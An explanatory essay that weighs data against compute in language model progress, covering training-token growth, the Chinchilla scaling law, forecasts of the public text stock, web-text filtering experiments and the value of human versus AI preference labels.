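The improvement from the 2012 RNN to the 2016 LSTM can be attributed mostly to compute or mostly to data. More parameters and more text, the compute share, account for 59% of it. More text and greater gains from each token account for 82%, and this is the data share if the gains per token reflect better text. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both include the 46.5% from more text. Not every pair fits both descriptions. Between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3, scaling accounts for 93% of the improvement and the two data columns for only 42%.

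People may also be asking different questions about the same models. Suppose a developer improves its training text and then trains two models on it. One is small and matches last year's best model with little compute because the text is better. The other is very large and beats every earlier model, mainly because of its size. Someone who studies how much compute a given level of ability requires will conclude that data mattered most, while someone who studies the most capable models will conclude that compute did.

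Even the 82% does not measure the contribution of the people who wrote the text, because it may include gains from better training methods, which they had no part in, and from better filtering, for which they deserve only some of the credit. To separate the effect of better text from that of better methods, researchers have to train the same network on text collections from different years.

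## How much came from training on more text

Training on more text is the easiest of data's contributions to study, because developers can count tokens and many publish the number. Epoch AI, which collects these figures, finds that training sets for language models have grown 3.7-fold a year. The table shows some examples of this growth.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
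| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | Early 2026 | 17 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 2026 | 25 trillion |
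| K2-Horizon 32B | K2 Team | 2026 | 22 trillion |

The counts for Trinity and Nemotron come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article about Nvidia's model. The table mixes two measures. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes Epoch's series, counts each token once, even if the model trained on it several times. Developers usually report the total number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. GPT-3's count is about 370 billion tokens by the first measure and 300 billion by the second.

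The number of training tokens grew almost exactly 3.7 times a year from GPT-2 to Qwen3, but the 2026 models fall below that trend. If it had continued from Qwen3, a model released in December 2026 would be trained on about 300 trillion tokens. Much of the recent text is also synthetic. VentureBeat reports that Trinity's training used more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, which would leave less human text than Llama 3 had two years earlier. The leading closed models may differ, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens.

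### The Chinchilla law

Before 2022, developers mostly spent extra compute on larger models. They were following a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results to a formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

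L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the loss, or prediction error. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. The terms on the right are:

- **E**, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way.
- **A / N^α**, the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets the size of this penalty and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
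- **B / D^β**, the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B and β playing the same roles. It reflects both the limited sample of text and the limited number of training steps.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss, which developers can lower. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

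DeepMind tested the conclusion with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model Gopher but trained on over four times as many tokens with the same compute budget. Both models drew on the same collection of text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, which may account for a little of the gain. The comparison is still about as close as anyone has come to a clean test of more text at large scale.

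The advice has held up better than the constants in the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the basic advice robust.

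| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### GPT-3 against Chinchilla

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the predictions below. The GPT-3 prediction is for a model of its size trained with DeepMind's text and methods, which OpenAI did not use.

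| Prediction | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: loss from limited size | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| GPT-3: loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.132 |
| Text's share of GPT-3's reducible loss | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-3: total loss | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| Chinchilla: total loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |

Either way, most of GPT-3's reducible loss came from training on too little text. The last row is less stable. With the published constants, no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large. With the corrected constants, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could, though it would need nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute. The original constants also give this second answer if β and the others are left unrounded. So the extra text was not strictly necessary for reaching Chinchilla's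 level, but doing without it would have taken far more compute.

With the corrected constants, a model trained on 300 billion tokens still cannot reach a loss below 1.949, however large it is, so any further improvement has to come from more text, better text or better training methods. The exact limit is doubtful because nobody can train an infinitely large model to check it. The formula also assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small model by as much as that of a large one. *Skaling* (2026) instead lets the effects of size and text interact, which cut the error in extrapolating to new model sizes by about two-thirds on one set of training runs.

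Benchmark scores do not rise in proportion to the fall in loss. GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on 300 billion tokens, but GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. The formula predicts that Gopher's larger size would lower the loss by only 0.009, compared with 0.026 for the change from Gopher to Chinchilla. Yet going from GPT-3 to Gopher added 16 points on MMLU, and going from Gopher to Chinchilla added fewer than 8. Differences in the text, or in how the two companies trained their models, probably mattered more than the formula accounts for. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later effects of demonstrations, preference labels and reinforcement learning.

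### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

The same formula gives a rough split for a longer period, from GPT-3 to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. The formula adds the two penalties, so the split does not depend on which input is increased first and needs no Shapley average. Llama 3.1 405B has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on about 53 times as many tokens. With the corrected constants, the text penalty falls by 0.101 and the size penalty by 0.015. More text therefore accounts for about 87% of the predicted improvement, or 92% with the published constants.

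These percentages account only for scale, and they rely on extrapolating a formula fitted on at most 500 billion tokens to 16 trillion. Still, they show how much of a gain credited to compute can come from text. Llama 3.1 used roughly 120 times the training compute of GPT-3, and most of the increase went into processing more text.

### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They reached it in three steps:

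1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes to a token, and allowing for uncertainty in each number, this comes to roughly 510 trillion tokens.
2. Only 10–40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on without hurting performance much.
3. A model can learn from the same text more than once, which makes the stock worth up to five times its size.

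The 300 trillion figure is therefore larger than the amount of distinct, usable text. The first two steps alone give about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon, a personal website, independently estimates that there are 60 trillion to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text.

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. "Fully use" means that a single model would train on all of it. They combined two projections of demand. One continued the past growth of training sets, which they put at 2.4 times a year, and the other worked out how much text future compute budgets would call for at 20 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the stock itself would grow by no more than 10% a year. (Some important sources of new public writing have since shrunk.)

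Because demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger would last less than three years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and private messages hold a few quadrillion tokens, but that using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy. Paying people to write would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

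An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed that about half of the good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and this finding multiplied the estimated stock by five. Allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. The stock in the current forecast likewise depends on what developers know how to use, as well as on what people have written.

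The 2026–2032 range is still the standard one. Data Stewards notes that the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual review of the field, repeats it. The largest training set in the table above is 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the effective stock, so nothing in the published counts suggests that anyone has used it all.

Much less text is available in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If Chinese also makes up 1.3% of tokens, the indexed web holds under 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering.

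### Reading the same text again

Repeating text helps because a model does not learn everything from it on the first pass. Each further pass teaches the model less because there is less left to learn. Developers were already repeating some text on a small scale in 2022. Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only about an eighth of the available GitHub code.

The forecast relies on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues from 2023. They found that repeating text, or mixing in more computer code, could make up for losing up to three-quarters of a text collection. They also estimated that unlimited repetition would make a collection worth 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiple at five because higher values would take very many passes over the text, and developers typically make between one and four. Repeating text doesn't reduce the compute needed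 for training.

Another way to get more out of a fixed collection of text is to train a larger model on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could continue progress for a while, with gains equal to those from up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling. Improvement would then level off, for the same reason that an infinitely large GPT-3 could improve only so much.

Models also learn more from the same amount of text when it is cleaner. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a quality score Q to the Chinchilla law, so that the text penalty becomes B / (D^β Q^γ). Q is 1 for clean text and falls as the text gets worse, and γ sets how strongly quality affects the penalty. To test the formula, they trained small models on text with seven different levels of added noise. The loss rose predictably with the noise, though moderate amounts raised it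 only slightly. Random noise is much easier to measure than the faults of real web pages, so the experiment supports the general idea more than any particular value of Q.

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Educating Silicon estimates that a 20-year-old has encountered about 200 million tokens of language, while Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as many. The comparison is unequal because people also learn by seeing, acting and asking questions. But it suggests that models need trillions of tokens partly because of how developers train them, and that better methods could reduce that need.

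### Small models trained on enormous amounts of text

Much of the growth in token counts was meant to make models cheaper to run, rather than as good as possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company also pays to run the model each time someone uses it, and a smaller model costs less to run. It can therefore make sense to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining.

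Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many as the recommended ratio implies. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. That is more than 40 times as many as the ratio implies.

Llama 3 8B is a useful comparison with Chinchilla because training it took only about 20% more compute. It has a ninth of the parameters and was trained on eleven times as many tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.02, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.97. Its real performance also reflects two more years of improvements in text and methods, which the formula leaves out. By this estimate, Meta used over 13 trillion additional tokens to get a model that was much cheaper to run but no more capable for the compute used to train it.

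More text would have added little to a model as small as Llama 3 8B. Doubling its training text would lower its predicted loss by 0.007, while doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.037 for the same training compute. For GPT-3, doubling the text would lower predicted loss by more than doubling the parameters would (0.030 versus 0.013). The gain from more text therefore depends on the model, and a small gain for today's small models doesn't mean the next very large model would also gain little.

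Overtraining also makes text run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock by 2027 if they trained their largest models at 5 times the recommended ratio, and by 2025 at 100 times the ratio.

### Whether progress slowed

Progress at the frontier has not slowed as published token counts levelled off. Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise faster with the first reasoning models, and its rise may have sped up again in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models about four months behind the leading closed ones scored 8 points lower on average, comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, a four-month gap would have been less than 5 points.

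This is evidence against the view that capabilities can rise only as fast as the supply of text. It is weaker evidence of what a real shortage would do, because developers may not have reached one, and nobody outside the leading companies knows whether their training sets stopped growing. Much of the recent progress probably came from what developers do after pretraining, since models without reasoning training improved far more slowly.

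## How much came from better-chosen text

The usual accounting credits gains from better text to algorithms. The argument that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress starts from this point. Its author, writing in August 2025, could name few algorithmic changes from the previous three years that had made a large difference. The main ones were reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks and mid-training, both of which depend heavily on their data.

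The central example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, and a model trained on Llama 2's kind of data would need vastly more compute to match it. The proposed explanation is that Qwen3 had more data, and that its data was much closer to what people test, such as mathematics, code and factual questions. Some of the gain must come from the amount of text, since Qwen3 trained on 18 times as many tokens, but the comparison can't separate that from the effect of better-chosen text.

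The argument is that this resembles the Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, which may partly reflect growing familiarity with the kind of thinking the tests require. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on that.

The author proposed testing this argument by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same amount of compute, to see whether the change in recipe or data mattered more. The author expected the data to matter more but had no results from such a test.

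### Old recipes on new text

In 2026, researchers ran a fuller version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other settings) and one public text collection, then trained models that combined a recipe from one year with text from another. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, about a trillion English tokens that a classifier picked from web crawls.

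The experimenters could not compare the models by prediction error, because each collection is easier or harder to predict. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated the gains as follows:

1. At each of five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from its own collection.
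2. They scored the chosen models on OLMES, with at least three training runs per point, and drew a curve of score against compute.
3. They took the score that the older text or recipe reached with a given amount of compute, and found the smallest amount with which the newer one reached it.
4. They divided the first amount by the second.

Between 2019 and 2025, better text gave a 12-fold gain at the largest budget (1.51-fold per year), and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold per year). Changing both at once gave less than the product of the two gains. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for about 66% of the sum of the two separate gains, roughly twice as much as recipes.

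At a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, the experimenters trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text collection. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of a new recipe seldom depended on having a particular collection. The other 12% includes noise and real interactions between the two.

The gain comes almost entirely from better text rather than more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on roughly 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the much greater size of the later collections brought little advantage.

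In two cases, the newer option did worse than the older one. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at smaller budgets but worse at the largest, which the experimenters suspect is due to noise in the tests. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including biomedical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText. Its variety may help little on OLMES, which consists of quizzes in ordinary English. The estimates for both also rely on extrapolated curves. The experimenters think the error margins for recipe gains in general are too narrow, because they could tune only a few settings, mainly the learning rate.

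The results may not hold for much larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 million times the experiment's top budget. The experimenters give several reasons why recipes may matter more at that scale. Many improvements in model design keep very large runs from failing or let them use thousands of chips efficiently, and neither helps a small model. Bad pages may also do less harm to a large model, because it has more capacity to spare. A strict filter leaves so little text that a frontier model would have to be trained on it dozens of times.

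The experiment also left out text written by paid experts, synthetic text and reinforcement learning tasks, which Qwen3's developers and their competitors have used heavily. These omissions could make data look less important than it is.

### How filtering works

Most of the later collections owe their quality to filtering. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, studied it by fixing the training recipe and changing only the text. They started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and reduced them to 3.8 trillion in four steps:

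1. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code and drops menus and other clutter. A good extractor raised scores by more than three points over the text that Common Crawl supplies.
2. Simple rules remove pages that are in the wrong language, look like spam or repeat themselves too much. One rule requires a page to contain at least two common English words such as "the" or "with".
3. Another program removes duplicates and near-duplicates.
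4. A classifier scores the remaining pages for quality, and the top 10% stay.

The classifier is a small program that sorts text by its words and short phrases. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half were examples of good text, from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and a set of instructions and answers largely written by models. Scores depended heavily on the choice of good examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the text this classifier selected scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tests, compared with 35.7 when the good examples were Wikipedia articles.

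A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text beat Meta's Llama 2 7B by five points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to choose the examples for training their classifier. The candidates included textbooks, pages a language model had rated highly and lessons a model had written. To test a candidate, they gave a model that had almost finished training a final 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the candidate, and checked whether its test scores rose. This took about 110 hours of processor time, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. They trained the classifier on the candidates that raised test scores and then used it to score the whole collection, so its scores indirectly predict which pages will improve a model's test results.

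It is tempting to think that such a classifier finds pages resembling the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier ranks a page by

(how likely the page is among the good examples) / (how likely it is on the ordinary web),

so a page can score well mainly because it is unlike the ordinary web. When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered more strictly, models usually did better on tests, but beyond some point they often became worse at predicting the good examples themselves. Much of the benefit comes from throwing bad text away.

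### Why the best filter depends on compute

The quality score Q that Subramanyam and colleagues added to the Chinchilla law helps explain what discarding bad text achieves. In their experiments, Q was the share of documents left intact. In the rest, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. For language modelling, they estimated both exponents in the text penalty, B / (D^β Q^γ), at about 0.40. When the exponents are equal, the penalty depends only on D × Q, the number of tokens in intact documents.

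The model then learns almost nothing from the garbled documents, but they do no harm. If half the collection is garbled, deleting that half halves the training compute without changing the loss. In a translation task with γ at 0.17 and β at 0.25, garbled examples still had some value, and a half-garbled collection was worth about 62% of a clean one.

On this account, filtering saves compute but adds no information, so a developer with plenty of compute and little text should filter less. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for models that learn from images and captions. A developer with enough compute to process six equal portions of data could use the best portion six times or the best three portions twice each. The better choice depends on how quickly data becomes less useful when repeated.

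For language models, researchers at Apple measured how the best filter changes in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web pages by similarity to benchmark questions and kept different fractions. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ operations, the top 10% at around 10²², and the top 30% at 10²³. They fitted the rule

percentage to keep = 0.00004 × compute^0.25,

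which reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than the largest runs use today. But the rule may not hold that far beyond the data, and the collection they started from had already had its duplicates and worst pages removed. When they held model size fixed and only lengthened training, the best filter loosened much more slowly, which matters for small models trained on enormous amounts of text.

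Mohri and colleagues went further and included unfiltered text in their comparison. They trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it, often for many passes. Most of the filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw text for the smallest model, but the raw text eventually beat all five for models with 330 million parameters or more. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped larger models, perhaps because the models could still learn which words belong together. Text that is clear but false should do more damage, though a small check of pages on exam topics found few that contradicted the right answer.

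They project that raw Common Crawl would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times today's largest runs, and they expect filtering to remain worthwhile until then. The projection is rough because it extends results from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger.

Li and colleagues found that ten filtering methods ranked much the same for models of 400 million and 7 billion parameters. But rankings can reverse with more training. Wang and colleagues compared FineWeb, a large web collection, with FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value. After 8 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu was ahead on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. After 380 billion, plain FineWeb was ahead on that test and several others. The 12-fold gain from better text is therefore good evidence about small models, but it probably overstates what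 the same filters would gain for frontier models.

### Whether better scores mean better models

Filtering for text that raises test scores could produce models that are good at the tests and little else. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from the Apple study. One version of its filter selected pages similar to questions from ten common benchmarks, without using the actual test questions. A second version used 39 other benchmarks. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on text chosen by each version and by the filter from *DataComp-LM*.

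| Filter | The ten common benchmarks | The 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Pages similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Pages similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| *DataComp-LM* filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks gave the best result on those and the worst on the other 39, so part of the gain was specific to the tests. But pages chosen for the 39 still gave better results on the ten than text without this last filter, which scored 63.3. Some pages are useful for many purposes, so a filter that finds them improves results on more than one kind of test.

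The gain also varies by subject. In another comparison, the filter aimed at the ten had the same effect as 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 times on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Science facts are concentrated in certain pages, while almost any page helps a model learn how pronouns work.

The newest collection in the recipe experiment, Ultra-FineWeb, has the same pattern. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, it raised the average score on nine tests by 3.6 points compared with plain FineWeb. About two-thirds of that gain came from ARC-Easy and its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, while the HellaSwag score fell slightly. All nine tests are also in OLMES, the set of ten that the experimenters used. A 12-fold gain on OLMES could therefore be considerably smaller on tests that the collection's makers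 had not used.

Data gets much less credit when progress is measured by how well a model predicts text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traces about 6,930-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain on this measure to particular changes in how models are built and trained, which leaves a factor of only about three for everything else, including data. Text chosen to help with exam questions doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting text, so the paper doesn't rule out a large role for data in test scores.

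### Better selection with little new writing

Ultra-FineWeb and the other recent collections were mostly selected from the same source, Common Crawl, so better data could account for a large share of progress without much new human effort.

The job of selecting text has also moved from people to machines. OpenWebText used Reddit users' links and upvotes to choose pages, while Ultra-FineWeb used a classifier trained partly on examples from other models. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training text. They also tried replacing a third of their filtered web text with human-curated sources, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but with their best filter it lowered the average score from 31.1 to 29.9.

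New writing may still explain part of the 12-fold gain, because recent crawls contain pages published after 2019. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of better selection. Repeating the comparison with the 2025 filter applied only to pages from 2019 or earlier would separate the two. If most of the gain remained, the newer pages would have contributed little.

The whole gain, including the part that came from better selection, still depended on the original writers' text. But much of that text already existed in 2019, and the main change afterwards was that developers got better at selecting from it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would gain by paying people to write new text.

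## What human preference labels add

Better text selection mostly reuses what people wrote years ago, but preference labels are new data that people produce for training. Each label carries very little information, yet a modest number of them can change how people rate a model far more than a large increase in its size would. It is less clear whether the labels make the model more capable, and whether they have to come from people.

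### From comparisons to a reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The training loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if the labeller chooses A, and −ln(0.27), or 1.31, if the labeller chooses B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, which moves the two scores further apart if the labeller chose A and closer together if the labeller chose B.

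Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Over many comparisons, the difference between two kinds of answer settles at the value that matches how often people choose each. The formula therefore gives a difference near zero both when nobody minds which answer they get and when half the labellers strongly prefer one and half the other.

### InstructGPT and the 100-fold claim

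The best-known result comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote roughly 13,000 demonstrations and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of answers, so the reward model learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

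OpenAI then trained GPT-3 models on the demonstrations, and trained them further to get higher scores from the reward model. This second stage used another 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no labels. A penalty kept each model close to its starting point, to discourage odd answers that the reward model overrated. For the largest model, this fine-tuning took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

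Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But on standard tests, human feedback did not make up for this more than 100-fold difference in size. The table gives scores without worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
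| SQuADv2 (reading) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French to English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

Human feedback barely changed the small model's score on HellaSwag and lowered its scores on the other three tests. The compute-equivalent gain would be very large if calculated from labellers' choices, but about 1 or less if calculated from this table.

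The labellers judged responses to prompts that came mainly from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. Classification and question answering, which public tests favour, made up only about 18% of use. GPT-3 often failed at the customers' tasks because it didn't attempt them. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story.

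The judges belonged to the same small group that had supplied the training labels, which could have inflated the result. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often. The reward model also correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by labellers outside its training data, compared with 72.4% for labellers in it. The new contractors came from the same hiring companies as the original group, so the check provides little evidence about what other people would prefer.

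Some of the improvement came from the demonstrations. When all the models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a model trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rates to score differences of 1.73 and 1.02. If these differences are additive, the comparisons supplied about 60% of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 and the demonstrations 40%. This split only divides up scores derived from labellers' choices, and it depends on the demonstrations having come first.

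### Replacing the labeller with a model

Preference labels go out of date. Lambert explains that they work best when the compared answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently. Meta therefore collected labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Developers can't simply reuse the comparisons they bought for an old model, so a cheap substitute for human labellers is attractive.

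In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran an early direct comparison of human and AI preference labels. They trained reward models on either human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used these reward models to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. PaLM 2 Large judged each pair of answers in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. Human evaluators then compared the trained models' answers with those of the small model before preference training.

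| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the starting model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the starting model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness are small enough that they could be due to chance. AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%. Lee and colleagues also combined both kinds of label, which did no better than human labels alone. These results show that developers could do without new human labels on these tasks, but they still depended on human data because the AI judge had learned from human writing.

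Later experiments found more use for people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a study from Microsoft, looked for the few pairs on which human attention would help most. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The researchers look for pairs where the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o's label or sees little difference between the answers. Those labels conflict with the general pattern, so they are more likely to be wrong.
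3. A program reverses the labels that conflict most strongly, and people label a batch of the other doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats from step 2.

When people labelled 6% of a dialogue collection, the reward model's agreement with human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. When they labelled 7% of a collection of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. Five rounds on the dialogue data without any human labels left agreement almost unchanged, at 75.7%.

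Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels and measured how often their answers beat those of the starting model.

| Labels used, with GPT-4o as the AI labeller | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

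A few targeted human labels did at least as well as a full set. Xu and colleagues suggest that the full set did worse because it included noisy and biased labels that their method left out. But the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the win rates don't directly measure what people would prefer. Agreement near 90% is also surprisingly high, given that OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The human labels in this experiment may have been more consistent than those a developer would normally get, which would make it easier to learn from a few of them.

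AI labels alone were of no use for dialogue in this study, although Lee and colleagues had found them as good as human labels on conversations from the same Anthropic collection. The two studies used different models, instructions and judges, and neither shows which of these differences mattered. Good results from AI feedback in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

### What the human contributes

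Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, come closer to explaining why human labels help. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and used people and models together to find the reliable ones. In one round, they measured how different ways of checking new pairs changed a reward model's average benchmark score. Pairs that people had checked raised the score by 2.3 points, while pairs that models had checked without human guidance raised it by only 0.1, which could be noise.

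A separate experiment varied what the people had to work with. Starting from a score of 71.0, the gains were:

- **0.4 points** when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers.
- **1.1 points** when they also had a model's notes on the type of task and what a good answer would need.
- **3.2 points** when they followed the full procedure, which required a search engine for factual claims and had an AI assistant run any code.

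The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment began, so the 0.4-point difference may not be a real gain. A person's unaided impression was hardly more useful than a model's. Most of the benefit came from looking things up and testing them. An AI judge with the same tools might be able to do some of this, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They also ran these comparisons on only one round, because repeating the whole process for each variation would have taken too long.

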